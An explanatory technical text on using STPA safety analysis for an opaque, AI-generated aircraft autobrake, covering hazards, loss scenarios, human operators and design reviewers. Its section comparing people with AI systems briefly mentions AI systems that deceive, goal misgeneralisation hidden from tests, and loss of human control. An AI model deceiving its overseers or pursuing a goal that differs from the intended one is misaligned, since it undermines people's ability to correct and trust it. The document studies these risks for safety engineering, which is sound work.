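| C-5: must not brake too weakly during the landing roll | The minimum level of braking |
| C-6: must not brake unevenly during the landing roll | The largest acceptable difference between left and right |

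Constraints can contradict each other, and engineers can find this out before a controller exists. Let P(c) mean that giving a command in context c leads to a hazard, N(c) that withholding it does, and R(c) that the controller must give it. Thomas requires:

- if P(c), then not R(c);
- if N(c), then R(c).

If P(c) and N(c) are both true, no controller can be safe in that context. Thomas found this conflict in seven of the 16 contexts in an analysis of a steam valve in a nuclear power station. In those seven, a pipe had ruptured and the other cooling systems were inadequate. Leaving the valve open could spread contamination, while closing it would cut off the only cooling that still worked. Resolving the conflict requires changing the design of the plant or its procedures, since training the controller for longer would not help.

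Once the constraints are consistent, engineers can include them in the specification they give to an AI system before it designs anything. They can also check every test against the constraints without knowing how the finished design works. In 20 simulated flights past a single tree in still air, the drone that Senczyszyn and colleagues tested had a 100% success rate at reaching its target, but it broke the rule to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. Engineers can also build a separate device that enforces some of the constraints during operation. But they cannot tell from a broken constraint whether to replace a sensor or retrain the controller, or in which other situations the constraint will be broken again.

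Engineers also have to keep the constraints separate from requirements about signals. C-1 applies when the aircraft has landed, but the autobrake receives only sensor readings. Thomas shows how to combine a table that links readings to conditions such as "landed" with a table that links those conditions to commands. The result is a black-box requirement, which specifies the right output for each set of inputs. An opaque design can satisfy it without containing anything that represents "landed".

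In the Moscow accident, however, the weight-on-wheels switches did not register the touchdown. An autobrake that relied on those switches and kept the brakes off would have met its black-box requirement but violated C-1. Engineers can use the black-box requirement for bench tests, but flight tests should check C-1 with a separate measurement of touchdown, such as a camera pointed at the wheels.

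## Loss scenarios, the step that depends on the process model

In step four, the analyst looks for reasons why the autobrake might violate constraint C-1, which requires it to brake after landing. For ordinary software, the analyst starts from a UCA and works backwards to the belief that would cause it, the feedback that would produce that belief, and whatever could make the feedback misleading. The analyst can still study how each sensor might give misleading feedback to the opaque autobrake, but cannot tell which belief would cause the UCA or which reading would produce that belief.

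Leveson and Thomas warn analysts not to stop at "flawed process model" as the cause of every UCA, because engineers cannot design a safeguard without knowing why the process model might be wrong. They also warn against listing single factors, such as "loss of power", without the chain of events that connects them to the hazard. Such a list is effectively an FMEA and can miss accidents that happen only when several factors combine. This mistake is easy to make with an opaque controller, because the chain often passes through the part that nobody can read.

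### Failed hardware and commands from other controllers

An autobrake without power gives no brake command, whatever its internal design. Leveson and Thomas's first scenario for UCA-1 is a failure of this kind, in which the autobrake's hardware fails during the landing roll and the aircraft does not slow enough. Engineers can examine the power supply, connectors and processor of an opaque autobrake as they would those of any other computer.

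Partial faults are harder to analyse. If a memory error changes one stored number in readable software, an engineer can look up what the number is for and follow its effects through the program. In a neural network, the same error might change nothing, or it might delay braking only on wet runways, and nobody can tell which without testing it.

A UCA can also result from another controller's unsafe command, such as the flight crew switching off the brake computer (BSCU) before the autobrake has finished. Leveson and Thomas deal with such commands in step three, as UCAs of the controller that gives them, so the analyst examines the crew and their procedures. Switching off the computer clearly stops the autobrake from braking, but it is less clear what an opaque autobrake would do if the crew armed and disarmed it several times in quick succession.

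### A control algorithm that nobody specified

Leveson and Thomas give three ways a control algorithm can be inadequate. The programmers may have implemented the specified algorithm incorrectly, the specified algorithm may itself be flawed, or it may have become inadequate as conditions changed.

Engineers can call an implementation wrong only if they have a specified rule to compare it with. The specification for a hand-written autobrake might require both weight-on-wheels switches to close before braking starts, and a reviewer might find that the program checks only one. The AI-generated autobrake has no such rule, so "flawed implementation of the specified algorithm" has no meaning here. Its developers specified the inputs, the outputs and perhaps a score to maximise, and the search or training produced the rest. Established safety standards for machinery have the same gap. According to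 *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026), they assume that engineers have fully specified a machine's behaviour at design time.

A smaller version of this fault remains possible, because engineers have to copy the finished design onto the aircraft's computer and may store its numbers less precisely to save memory. They can check the copy by giving it and the original the same inputs and comparing the commands each produces. If the commands match, the copy is probably faithful, but the original may still be unsafe.

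Engineers usually cannot find a flaw in the algorithm itself, although they can measure some of its symptoms. In Leveson and Thomas's example, processing delays inside the BSCU cause the brake command to come too late after touchdown (UCA-3). Engineers can time this delay from outside the autobrake. It is harder to find out whether the autobrake treats an earlier command as having worked, and so gives no brake command because it registers the aircraft as already braking. Leveson and Thomas note that engineers can check an automated algorithm for this flaw but have more difficulty ruling it out in people. An opaque autobrake's algorithm, though automated, is no easier to check than a pilot's reasoning.

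An algorithm can also become inadequate because the aircraft changes. If an airline fits stronger brakes, an engineer can search a readable program for every constant that depends on brake strength. With the opaque autobrake, the engineer knows the change might matter but not which part of the design it affects.

Updates to the controller cause a similar difficulty. Leveson and Thomas report that manufacturers can send new software to some aircraft over the internet without involving the pilot or the airline's maintenance staff. Reviewers of ordinary software can read the changed lines, but retraining a neural network may change almost every number in it, and a list of those changes would not show which landings the update affects.

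For security, Leveson and Thomas add the possibility that an attacker introduced the flaw. Engineers can restrict access to the files of an opaque design, but they cannot check for tampering by reading the design.

### Four causes of a wrong process model

A process model can be wrong for four reasons, according to Leveson and Thomas:

- the controller receives wrong feedback;
- it receives correct feedback but misinterprets or ignores it;
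- it receives feedback late or not at all;
- the feedback it needs does not exist in the design.

Wrong feedback often has a cause that engineers can investigate without understanding the controller. In 2008 a Learjet 60 crashed during a rejected take-off in South Carolina. A tyre exploded and damaged sensors on the landing gear, according to Thomas, in *STPA intro*. The computer then registered the aircraft as flying, ignored the pilots' commands for reverse thrust, and instead increased thrust. Even with an opaque controller, an analyst could foresee the sensor damage, because the position of the sensors and the path of flying rubber don't depend on the controller's design. But the analyst could not say whether the damage would make the controller register the aircraft as flying.

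Late or missing feedback divides in the same way. In another of Leveson and Thomas's scenarios for UCA-1, the BSCU gives no brake command because it receives no sign of touchdown and registers the aircraft as airborne. They list several possible reasons:

- the wheels skim over a wet runway and turn too slowly;
- filtering delays the wheel-speed signal;
- a crosswind landing produces conflicting signals about whether the aircraft is on the ground;
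- the wheel-speed sensors fail;
- the switches that detect the ground fail.

All five apply equally to an opaque design, but engineers don't know what its controller does while it waits for feedback. Some controllers use a default value until then. For example, the collision-warning system TCAS starts with values that are correct for an aircraft on the ground, so they may be wrong if a pilot restarts it in flight. Engineers can look up the defaults in readable software, but an opaque autobrake may have defaults that nobody chose.

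If the design lacks some feedback altogether, the analyst can usually find the gap in step two by comparing the wiring with the required process model. However, the autobrake may use a cue missing from the diagram, so the analyst cannot be sure the gap will cause a UCA.

Misinterpretation happens entirely inside the controller. Leveson and Thomas describe controllers that update the wrong process model, take a signal to represent something else, or have no process model for the condition the signal indicates. To check any of these explanations, an analyst has to compare the signal with the controller's process model. An analyst who cannot find that model cannot tell from behaviour alone whether the controller misread the signal or followed a bad rule.

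### The wheel-speed scenario, sentence by sentence

The anti-skid scenario for UCA-1 is a case of misinterpretation. The table gives the full scenario and marks the sentences an analyst can no longer write for the opaque autobrake.

| Sentence in the scenario | Opaque autobrake | Repair lost with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The crew has armed the autobrake, and the aircraft begins its landing roll. | Still possible | None |
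| During anti-skid operation, the wheel-speed signal drops to zero for a moment while the aircraft is still moving. | Still possible | None |
| The autobrake takes the zero to mean that the aircraft has stopped. | Not possible | Confirm a stop with a second signal, such as the inertial reference unit |
| Because it registers the aircraft as stopped, it gives no brake command. | Not possible | Change the rule so that braking continues until the stop has lasted for a set time |
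| The autobrake therefore gives no brake command during the landing roll (UCA-1). | Possible without "therefore" | None |
| The aircraft slows too little (H-4.1). | Still possible | None |

The analyst can still write that the signal might drop to zero and that the brakes might stay off, but not that one causes the other. Engineers could test for a connection by feeding the autobrake a brief zero on a workbench. Suppose they do this and it stops braking. At least three explanations would fit:

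- The autobrake registers the aircraft as stopped. The repair is to confirm the stop with another signal.
- It registers the wheel-speed sensor as broken and leaves braking to the crew. The repair is to tolerate short interruptions.
- It registers a locked wheel and releases the brakes so that the wheel can turn again, but does so for too long. The repair is to shorten the release.

A second signal to confirm a stop would not help if the autobrake is reacting to a locked wheel. With readable software, an engineer could trace the zero wheel-speed reading through the program and choose the right repair.

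Engineers could also filter the wheel-speed signal before it reaches the autobrake, for example by removing any zero that lasts less than half a second. But brake computers also use wheel speed to detect skids, so if the opaque design prevents skids as well, the filter might hide a locked wheel from it. In a readable BSCU, an engineer could filter the signal only where the program checks for a stop and leave the anti-skid function with the original. Nobody knows whether or where the opaque design separates these two uses of the signal.

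Leveson and Thomas classify this kind of reading in two ways. In the worked scenario, they treat it as correct feedback that the BSCU misinterprets. In their list of sensor problems, they give zero speed from locked wheels on a moving aircraft as an example of a correct but misleading report. The choice hardly matters for readable software, because engineers can work on either the feedback or how the software interprets it. For an opaque controller, treating the zero as a sensor problem is better, because engineers can then look for a sensor that does not read zero in a skid, such as one that measures the aircraft's speed over the ground.

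### Correct commands, badly executed

A hazard can also arise when the controller gives a safe command but the command doesn't have its intended effect. In Leveson and Thomas's examples, the BSCU sends the brake command, but a wiring error stops it from reaching the actuator, or a hydraulic leak leaves too little pressure. Someone may already have switched the brakes to an alternate mode that bypasses the BSCU, or the brakes may work but the tyres slide on a wet runway. None of these scenarios depends on how the autobrake reached its decision.

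Leveson and Thomas also describe a fatal accident of this type on a military aircraft. A maintenance worker engaged a mechanical lock to keep the bomb bay door open while working in its path. People in the cockpit commanded the door to close, but the lock held it open. When the worker released the lock several hours later, the door closed in response to the earlier command and killed the worker. An analyst could find this danger by studying the lock and the door mechanism, even if an opaque device had given the command.

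The analyst can still write these scenarios only if engineers understand the rest of the system or can measure how it responds, as with an AI-generated valve. Even then, the analyst can follow a scenario only until feedback returns to the autobrake. If a worn valve applies the brakes slowly, the analyst can predict weak deceleration at first, but the autobrake then receives the wheel speeds and might brake harder, wait or release the brakes. If the accident depends on that next command, part of the scenario is again unknown.

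### Analyses of aircraft flown by neural networks

Engineers have already used STPA on controllers that are hard to explain. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes an analysis done before test flights of the XQ-58A, a large uncrewed aircraft, in 2023. Neural networks trained by reinforcement learning commanded the aircraft's roll rate, its throttle and how hard it pulled up or down. The team treated the AI as a black box that "could do anything at any time" and examined whether the surrounding safeguards could handle whatever it did. The work took three sessions totalling 11 days, including training in STPA.

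The team reported three main findings:

- The limits on individual commands could not block dangerous combinations of commands, or swings that grew larger over time.
- Engineers could not easily change the altitude and speed limits of the automatic cut-off, so they could not test it without flying to the real limits.
- The remote pilot had no direct indication of whether the network was in control.

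All three are useful, and all three concern equipment outside the network. This is partly because the team set out to study test operations, not the internal design. The analysis therefore shows that STPA can find real problems around an opaque controller, but it is not evidence that the team tried and failed to explain the network's decisions.

In the same presentation, Bowers and Thomas show what an explanation looks like when analysts can describe the controller's reasoning. Their example is an autonomous aircraft, such as the X-47B, that abandons a landing when it has too little fuel to try again. The controller's process model contains the false belief that the crosswind is too strong, and its rule is to abandon the landing at once in a strong crosswind. It has no measurement of the wind at the landing site, so it infers the crosswind from how far the aircraft is slipping sideways at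 a higher altitude.

Each part of this explanation suggests a repair. Engineers can supply a crosswind measurement from the ground, make the software wait for a reading at lower altitude, or give low fuel priority over crosswind. An analyst who treated the controller as a black box could still write that it might abandon a landing when fuel is low, but that would not lead them to the assumption about sideways slip.

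A similar difference between people and networks appears in an earlier paper, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022). The paper describes a hypothetical test in which a neural network flies one aircraft into formation with another. Before analysing individual UCAs, it lists 14 general scenarios, including lost GPS signals, lost data links, icing and the wake of the other aircraft. For pilots, these include mental causes such as distraction, fixation on a target and disorientation, but there is no comparable entry for the network. The closest is that the aircraft manoeuvres in a way the lead pilot does not expect, which describes the behaviour but not its cause.

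### Thomas's four classes of scenario

Practitioners complained that step four felt improvised compared with the strict format of a UCA. In response, Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, presents a more formal method. It sorts scenarios into four classes according to where in the control loop things go wrong. For UCA-1, with the weight-on-wheels switches as feedback, they are:

| Class | Scenario for UCA-1 |
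|---|---|
| Unsafe controller behaviour | The switches correctly show that the aircraft has landed, but the autobrake gives no brake command. |
| Unsafe feedback | The aircraft has landed, but the switches do not show it. |
| Unsafe control path | The autobrake gives the brake command, but the brakes do not receive it. |
| Unsafe process behaviour | The brakes receive the command, but they do not respond properly. |

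An analyst can write all four scenarios without knowing anything about the inside of the autobrake. Doing this for each of the six UCAs produces 24 broad scenarios. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies similar classes, phrased as questions, to an AI system, where the possible losses include loss of human control over an organisation's code. After an incident, investigators can also work out which class applies if a recorder stored the feedback entering the autobrake, the command leaving it and the command reaching the brakes.

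The analyst next looks for solutions, before working out detailed causes. This order suits an opaque design because some solutions do not depend on the cause. Thomas applies the method to the Mars Polar Lander, beginning with a scenario in which the touchdown signal correctly shows that the craft is in the air but the controller still cuts the engines. From this scenario alone, the analyst can propose a mechanical lock that prevents a cut-off before landing, and a requirement that the software must not cut the engines without an active landing signal. The real software lacked that requirement. Engineers could apply both solutions to a lander with an opaque controller, but they would have to rely on tests to find out whether the controller met the requirement.

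### The controller as an input-output box

To find detailed causes of unsafe controller behaviour, Thomas treats the controller as a transfer function, which turns inputs into outputs. The analyst fixes the input as the correct signal and the output as the unsafe command, then asks why the controller would make that decision. The simplest approach is to ask the engineers who know the system, but no engineer can answer this for an opaque design. On one real project, the engineers answered in under 15 minutes, explaining for example that the controller would use a default in certain conditions and ignore other signals.

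Thomas's more rigorous approach is to examine six parts of a generic controller: its responsibilities, control algorithm, process model, interpretation of inputs, internal modes and other inputs. Engineers know the responsibilities of the opaque autobrake from its specification, and they can vary the inputs they know about, but the other four parts are hidden.

A table in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) pairs faults in updating the process model with faults in the feedback, such as an update that comes too late with a signal that does. For an opaque controller, the analyst can fill in only the feedback half of each pair.

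The method goes much further with unsafe feedback. The lander's sensors reported a touchdown whenever vibration exceeded a threshold, so Thomas has the analyst ask specialists what could cause that much vibration during descent. The specialists could suggest the unfolding of the legs or the opening of the parachute without knowing how the software worked. For the autobrake, the analyst would ask what could make wheel speed read zero while the aircraft is moving, such as a locked wheel, a layer of water under the tyres or a broken sensor. Engineers can then reproduce the signal each cause would produce and see what the autobrake does.

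Testers also have to reproduce the timing of the inputs, because a controller may respond to something that happened earlier. A tester who gave the lander's software correct readings for only the last 40 metres of the descent would have missed the effect of the stored touchdown signal.

Engineers cannot test every possible history. Suppose the autobrake takes 50 readings a second from each of three inputs, and each reading can only be high or low. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations at each instant, and 8⁵⁰, or about 10⁴⁵, possible histories in one second. Most of these could never occur on a real aircraft, but engineers still have to choose which of the rest to test. Scenarios about unsafe feedback provide some good candidates. If the software is readable, its stored variables provide more, because they show what the controller can retain.

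Thomas tells analysts to stop refining a controller scenario at the controller's boundary, once they have identified the inputs that would trigger the UCA. Engineers may be able to identify such inputs for an opaque autobrake by experiment. If they found a sequence of readings that stops it from braking, they could try to prevent that sequence. But they would not know which other sequences have the same effect, as they might if they understood the reason.

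Thomas reports that every application of the formal method so far has uncovered important scenarios missing from earlier work, including flaws in aircraft control systems that had already passed certification. Thomas developed the method, and a second analysis of almost any complex system might find something new, so a comparison with equal time and staff would be stronger evidence. Thomas also suggests that the formal structure could allow mathematical proofs of coverage. A proof that the four classes cover the whole control loop would not show that the analyst had found every cause within each class, and for an opaque controller, most of the undiscovered causes are likely to involve unsafe controller behaviour.

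### Which causes an analyst can still examine

In the table below, "intact" means an analyst can examine the cause about as well as with readable software. "Weakened" means only part of the explanation is available, and "lost" means the explanation would have to come from inside the opaque design.

| Cause | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Complete failure of the controller or its power supply | Intact | The controller gives no command, whatever its design |
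| Partial hardware fault in the controller | Weakened | Engineers can foresee the fault but not its effect on commands |
| Flawed implementation of the specified algorithm | Lost | Nobody specified an algorithm; engineers can check only that the finished design was copied correctly |
| Flawed algorithm | Lost | Nobody can read the rule, although engineers can measure symptoms such as delay |
| Algorithm that becomes inadequate over time | Weakened | Engineers know what has changed on the aircraft but not which part of the design depends on it |
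| Flaw introduced by an attacker | Weakened | Engineers can protect the files but cannot inspect the design for tampering |
| Unsafe command from another controller | Intact | The analyst examines the controller that gave the command |
| Wrong feedback | Weakened | Engineers can explain the wrong reading but not predict the response to it |
| Correct feedback misinterpreted or ignored | Lost | The error is entirely inside the controller |
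| Late or missing feedback | Weakened | Engineers can explain the delay but do not know what the controller does while it waits |
| Necessary feedback absent from the design | Weakened | The required process model exposes the gap, but the controller may use an unlisted cue |
| Sensor, signal or environmental problem behind bad feedback | Intact | The problem is outside the controller |
| Command lost, delayed or altered on its way to the brakes | Intact | The wiring and actuators are open to inspection |
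| Brakes or aircraft respond badly to a correct command | Intact | The explanation lies in the hydraulics, tyres and runway, provided that engineers understand them |
| Brakes come on without a command | Intact | The fault is in the actuator or the brakes |

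## Human operators and design reviewers as controllers with unreadable beliefs

An analyst cannot tell whether the opaque autobrake has misread its wheel-speed signal. But nobody can observe a pilot's beliefs directly either, and STPA has always covered pilots. Analysts might therefore seem to know already how to deal with a controller whose beliefs are hidden.

Leveson and Thomas describe a case in which a problem with operators' behavior could be solved without access to their thoughts. Pilots at the University of Graz kept breaking the brake pedals of a flight simulator, although the same pedals lasted in the real aircraft. A real aircraft's nose dips slightly as it comes to a stop, as a car's does, but the simulator software left this movement out. Without that cue, the pilots braked harder and longer than they needed to. The best remedy was to add it to the software.

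### Three questions about a human controller

In *Engineering for Humans*, France and Thomas (2017) extended STPA to help analysts understand why an unsafe action can seem appropriate to the person who takes it. They demonstrated the extension on pilots' control of pitch during stall recovery, using scenarios from the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In an MIT thesis on the same method, also titled *Engineering for humans*, France explains that ordinary STPA directs analysts to the conditions behind a human error but gives little guidance on why people behave as they do.

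The extension has the analyst ask three questions about a human controller:

- How did the operator choose this action? The answer may involve goals, skills or time pressure.
- What did the operator know or believe? This covers the current state of the process, the way it behaves, and the environment.
- How did the operator come to believe it? The belief may come from feedback, training or experience, or the operator may have held it from the start.

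A pilot who knows the state of a process can still misunderstand its behaviour. For example, a pilot may know that the autobrake is armed but wrongly expect it to keep holding the aircraft after it has stopped, and a light showing "armed" would not correct that mistake.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems* (Harrington, 2025) extends France's method from operators to managers and regulators, and explains how human controllers differ from technical ones. Engineers can program a computer to use all the data it receives, and its response depends on its mode. People notice only some of the data that reaches them, and their response depends on which goal matters most at the time. The opaque autobrake fits neither description well, because it receives all its inputs, as a computer does, but nobody knows which of them it uses.

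### A pilot who leaves the steering to the computer

*A System Safety Assessment of an Unmanned, Solar-Powered Stratospheric Aircraft* (Stoll, 2020) applied the extension to a German Aerospace Center project. The aircraft is meant to stay at an altitude of 15 to 20 kilometres for at least 90 days. It takes off from the top of a moving vehicle. During the launch, a human Safety Pilot watches the aircraft and remotely controls its attitude (pitch, roll and yaw). One unsafe control action is that the Safety Pilot does not control the attitude before take-off. The aircraft could then tilt towards the vehicle or the ground, or its structure could be overloaded.

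To explain this, Stoll lists everything the Safety Pilot might have beliefs about. The list has eleven entries, including the aircraft, its automated controller, the driver of the vehicle and the conditions in the surrounding airspace. Most entries have possible states and possible behaviours. Stoll then looks for false beliefs that would lead the pilot not to steer, and finds four. Two of them concern the automated controller, which does not steer when it is in "Safety Mode":

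- The pilot believes that the controller is in some other mode and is therefore steering. This is a mistake about its state, and the remedy is to teach pilots that it is always in Safety Mode before take-off.
- The pilot knows that it is in Safety Mode but believes that it steers in that mode. This is a mistake about its behaviour, and the remedy is to teach pilots what the mode does.

Stoll also considers how such beliefs arise. The aircraft may behave so steadily that the pilot gets the impression it needs no steering. The remedy in this case is to warn pilots that accidents typically happen this way and show them examples.

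Stoll derived these beliefs from the control structure. The method therefore requires a list of mistakes that a person in that position could plausibly make, rather than access to what a particular person believes. Stoll's list is a prediction about a design that was still changing, so it is not evidence of what real pilots got wrong.

An analyst could write a similar list for the opaque autobrake, which might register the aircraft as airborne or already stopped, or itself as disarmed. But the list would include only mistakes that engineers find plausible, because they expect the autobrake to work in roughly a certain way. It would omit "treats a dip in the supply voltage as a sign of landing". Stoll's remedies for these beliefs also carry over poorly, because they consist of telling the pilot something. Engineers cannot tell the autobrake that a zero reading may come from a locked wheel.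 They could retrain it on such readings, but the retraining might also change how it brakes in other situations.

### The argument from people to AI systems

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) examines how people could lose control of systems that contain AI. Barrett and colleagues chose STPA partly because it already handles systems in which people control and are controlled, and they draw a parallel between people and AI systems. Both, they write, are "grown" and rely on very large neural networks that are somewhat inscrutable, and both may understand their own situation and deceive others. Analysts have also applied STPA to organisations in which one chief executive controls thousands of employees who can collectively do far more than the executive. Barrett and colleagues offer this as a case of a weaker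 intelligence controlling a stronger one.

They acknowledge that the comparison has limits, since AI systems may differ from people in speed, in how strongly training has optimised them, and in how widely they can deceive. These differences matter little for the autobrake, which does not detect when it is being tested. It matters more that engineers have a great deal of evidence about people that does not come from examining their thoughts directly.

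The framework from Barrett and colleagues also leaves out the hardest case, an automated AI controller. It makes a human the controller and places the AI inside the controlled process. They tried it on an invented case, in which an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to search chat messages for bomb threats, and found it straightforward to apply. This supports using STPA to examine the people and equipment around an AI system, but it does not show how to work out what an opaque controller believes.

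### Evidence about people that an opaque design lacks

Analysts share a psychology with the people they study, but the insight this gives them is less reliable than it seems. The explanation for the broken simulator pedals is convincing partly because anyone who has parked a car knows the feeling of the final dip. According to Harrington, engineers often assume they can spot human-factors problems simply because they are human, and research has not borne this out. Specialists, however, can draw on decades of experiments on attention and memory, which show, for example, that a person busy with one task may not take in an alarm about another. For AI-generated designs, analysts have only a rough equivalent, such as the knowledge that a trained system may exploit any cue that happened to predict success in training. An analyst who knows this will look for odd cues but will not know which ones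 to expect.

Analysts can also interview people. Thomas gives a simplified account of the 2013 crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 at San Francisco. During the landing, the pilot moved the thrust levers to idle, and the autothrottle, which normally manages engine power, switched to HOLD mode. When the aircraft sank below its intended path, the pilot raised the nose to slow the descent. In HOLD the autothrottle did not add power, and the aircraft hit a sea wall. The pilots survived, so investigators could ask them what they had expected the autothrottle to do. People misremember and may protect themselves, but an interviewer can ask further questions and compare several accounts. Analysts cannot question the autobrake. They could question a controller built on a language model, but its answer might not describe what produced the command.

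A controller's training gives analysts evidence about its beliefs before an accident happens. *The use of System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) on Novel Tiltrotor Aircraft* (Basnight, 2024) studies aircraft that combine features of helicopters and aeroplanes. Pilots trained on one or the other have different mental models, so an analyst who knows a pilot's background can foresee some of the likely confusion. The training history of an autobrake that learned from examples shows which landings it encountered but not what it learned from them. A human pilot's instructor, by contrast, usually knows what a lesson was meant to teach and can test whether the pilot understood it.

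Written procedures give the analyst a reasonable first guess about what a pilot will do. If the checklist requires the crew to arm the autobrake before landing, most crews will, and the analyst can concentrate on why some might not. The opaque autobrake has only a specification of what it must achieve, not a procedure for achieving it.

France's method depends on the last of these sources, accident records. According to Stoll, it is based on common accidents that investigators had blamed on the operator. One crew may well repeat another's mistake, because people resemble each other. A new AI-generated design has no accident record, and an earlier design's record may not apply to it, since a second search or training run can produce a design that works differently.

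In a few respects, an opaque design is easier to study than a person. Every copy of the autobrake's software is the same, so a fault that engineers find in one aircraft exists in all of them. Engineers can also reset the autobrake and replay the same landing a thousand times with one input changed, whereas a pilot would remember the earlier runs. These advantages help engineers find out what the autobrake does, but they help less in predicting what it will do on a landing that nobody thought to replay. Knowledge of human nature is most useful for predicting what pilots will do in such untested situations.

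The comparison with people therefore shows that STPA is possible when a process model is hidden, but not that analysts can explain the autobrake's decisions as well as a pilot's. Analysts need evidence to explain a pilot's decisions, and most of that kind of evidence is unavailable for the autobrake.

### The reviewer as a controller

The method for human controllers suits the engineer who decides whether to approve the autobrake for flight much better than it suits the autobrake itself. This reviewer is part of the control structure for the system's development. The reviewer's control actions are to approve the design, reject it, restrict it to certain conditions, or withdraw an earlier approval. The controlled process is the use of the autobrake on the airline's aircraft. Feedback comes from test reports, incident reports and notices of changes to the aircraft.

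Harrington analyses a regulator in this way. The example is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the unsafe control action is that the FDA does not audit a manufacturer whose medical devices perform below the required standard. Thomas's four classes of scenario apply to it directly:

- Performance reports correctly show the problem, but the FDA does not order an audit.
- The reports do not show the problem.
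- The FDA orders an audit, but nobody carries it out.
- The audit takes place, but the manufacturer keeps making unsafe devices.

The reviewer of the autobrake has beliefs and can state them, so none of the three meanings of "unknown" is a serious obstacle. But the reviewer's process model is incomplete, and everyone involved knows it. The reviewer knows what the autobrake did in the tests but not why. In the table below, the context of each unsafe control action is again a fact about the aircraft, and the reviewer's possible belief is in a separate column. All six unsafe control actions can lead to too little deceleration on landing (H-4.1).

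| Unsafe control action | Type | Belief that could cause it | Feedback that would correct the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer approves the autobrake for all runways when it brakes too late on wet ones | Provided | The tests covered wet runways | A list of the conditions tested, beside a list of the conditions of use |
| The reviewer rejects the autobrake when the older model still in service brakes less reliably | Provided | Keeping the older model adds no danger | Results for both models on the same landings |
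| The reviewer restricts the autobrake to dry runways when its failures depend on the aircraft's electric pumps | Provided | Water on the runway causes the failures | Tests that vary the runway and the pumps separately |
| The reviewer does not withdraw approval when the airline has fitted pumps with which the autobrake fails to brake | Not provided | The pumps have nothing to do with the brakes | Notice of every change to the aircraft, and new landing tests |
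| The reviewer lifts a wet-runway restriction before engineers have corrected the late braking | Stopped too soon | A year without incidents shows that the fault has gone | The number of wet landings on which crews used the autobrake that year |
| The reviewer withdraws approval before crews know that they must brake by hand | Too early | The airlines have already told their crews | Confirmation from the airlines that every crew has received the notice |

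The list includes rejection because rejecting a new design leaves something else in use that may be worse. Lifting the restriction resembles a scenario that Barrett and colleagues describe, in which people relax a safeguard because nothing has gone wrong, although they may only have been lucky. If the restriction worked, crews hardly used the autobrake on wet runways, so a year without incidents is almost no evidence of how the autobrake would perform there.

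Better feedback would not prevent all six actions, because the reviewer may hold correct beliefs and still choose badly. Barrett and colleagues describe people who know they should shut down an AI system but will not do so because their organisation depends on it. An airline that relies on the autobrake to schedule flights to short runways would put similar pressure on the reviewer. Harrington adds that a controller may lack the authority to act. If only the manufacturer can withdraw the autobrake, a reviewer who learns about the new pumps can only write a letter. The remedy in both cases is to change who decides and whom that person answers to.

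### Good test results taken for understanding

The fourth action in the table is the most instructive for an opaque design, because it can happen even when every test report is accurate. Suppose again that the autobrake responds to the voltage dip that the pumps cause after touchdown.

The developers run 500 test landings, all with the original pumps, and the brakes come on correctly every time. They write in their report that the autobrake "detected touchdown" on all 500, but the tests showed only that the brakes came on after touchdown. The reviewer sees from the wiring diagram that the weight-on-wheels switches are connected to the autobrake, and from the specification that the autobrake is supposed to use them. From these three documents, the reviewer concludes that the autobrake applies the brakes because the switches close, and approves it.

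Two years later the airline fits gentler pumps that cause no dip. The reviewer believes the switches trigger the brakes, so asks for no new landing tests and has no reason to withdraw approval until somebody reports that the brakes did not come on.

This belongs to Thomas's class of unsafe feedback, because the test results did not show what the autobrake was responding to. Harrington describes a general pattern in which the controller treats an input as a direct indication of the system's status when the input measures something else that usually accompanies that status. Barrett and colleagues describe the same mistake in terms of goals. The person in charge believes that an AI system pursues X, but training gave it a slightly different goal, X′, and the tests cannot distinguish between the two. For the autobrake, X is "brake after landing" and X′ is "brake after a voltage dip".

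More tests of the same kind would make matters worse, because after 5,000 landings with the original pumps, the reviewer would be more confident but know no more about the pumps. If engineers built a simulator from recordings of the same flights, including the supply voltage, it could add to the false confidence. The simulated landings would agree with the real ones, and the reviewer might count this as independent confirmation. Harrington also lists this pattern, in which several sources of information seem separate but share an origin, so they are all wrong together.

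The developers could help by reporting their observations separately from their explanations. For example, they could record "The brakes came on within two seconds of touchdown on 500 landings with the original pumps" as an observation, and "The autobrake detects touchdown from the weight-on-wheels switches" as an explanation that needs its own tests.

Before engineers carry out the test landing with all three listed inputs frozen, the reviewer can also write down what they expect to happen. A reviewer who believes that the autobrake relies on the switches will predict that the brakes stay off. If the brakes come on, the reviewer learns that the belief was wrong, without anyone having to read the design. A correct prediction is weaker evidence, because a wrong explanation can predict some results correctly. A reviewer who cannot make a prediction at all learns that their earlier successes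 did not amount to understanding.

### What auditors look for

A reviewer may also have to judge whether the STPA itself was done properly, and the J3307 standard gives a basis for this. Vernacchia explains that it divides each of the four steps into sub-steps and sets out the objectives, activities and required deliverables of each, and that the team must document every deliverable. The standard also covers management support, the role of an experienced facilitator, and a written plan for the analysis. A later talk, *Learnings from Creation of SAE J3307* (Vernacchia, 2025), reports that the task force used SAE's existing FMEA standard as its template.

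An opaque controller does not justify omitting step four. SAE International's *SAE J3307* covers causes of loss that include the behaviour and decision-making of automation, and operating assumptions that can lead to losses. The claim that the autobrake detects touchdown from the switches is one such assumption until someone has tested it.

*Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) describes an audit based on J3307. A government had paid for several years of STPA on an important information system, but the results were disappointing even though the engineers were talented. The auditors had to help the sponsor decide whether to continue, change course or pause. They examined the documents, interviewed the people involved, and scored the project on 70 items, from 0 for "not addressed" to 3 for "fully addressed".

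| Score | Number of items |
|---|---|
| 0: not addressed | 57 |
| 1: partially addressed | 10 |
| 2: mostly addressed | 1 |
| 3: fully addressed | 0 |
| Not applicable | 2 |

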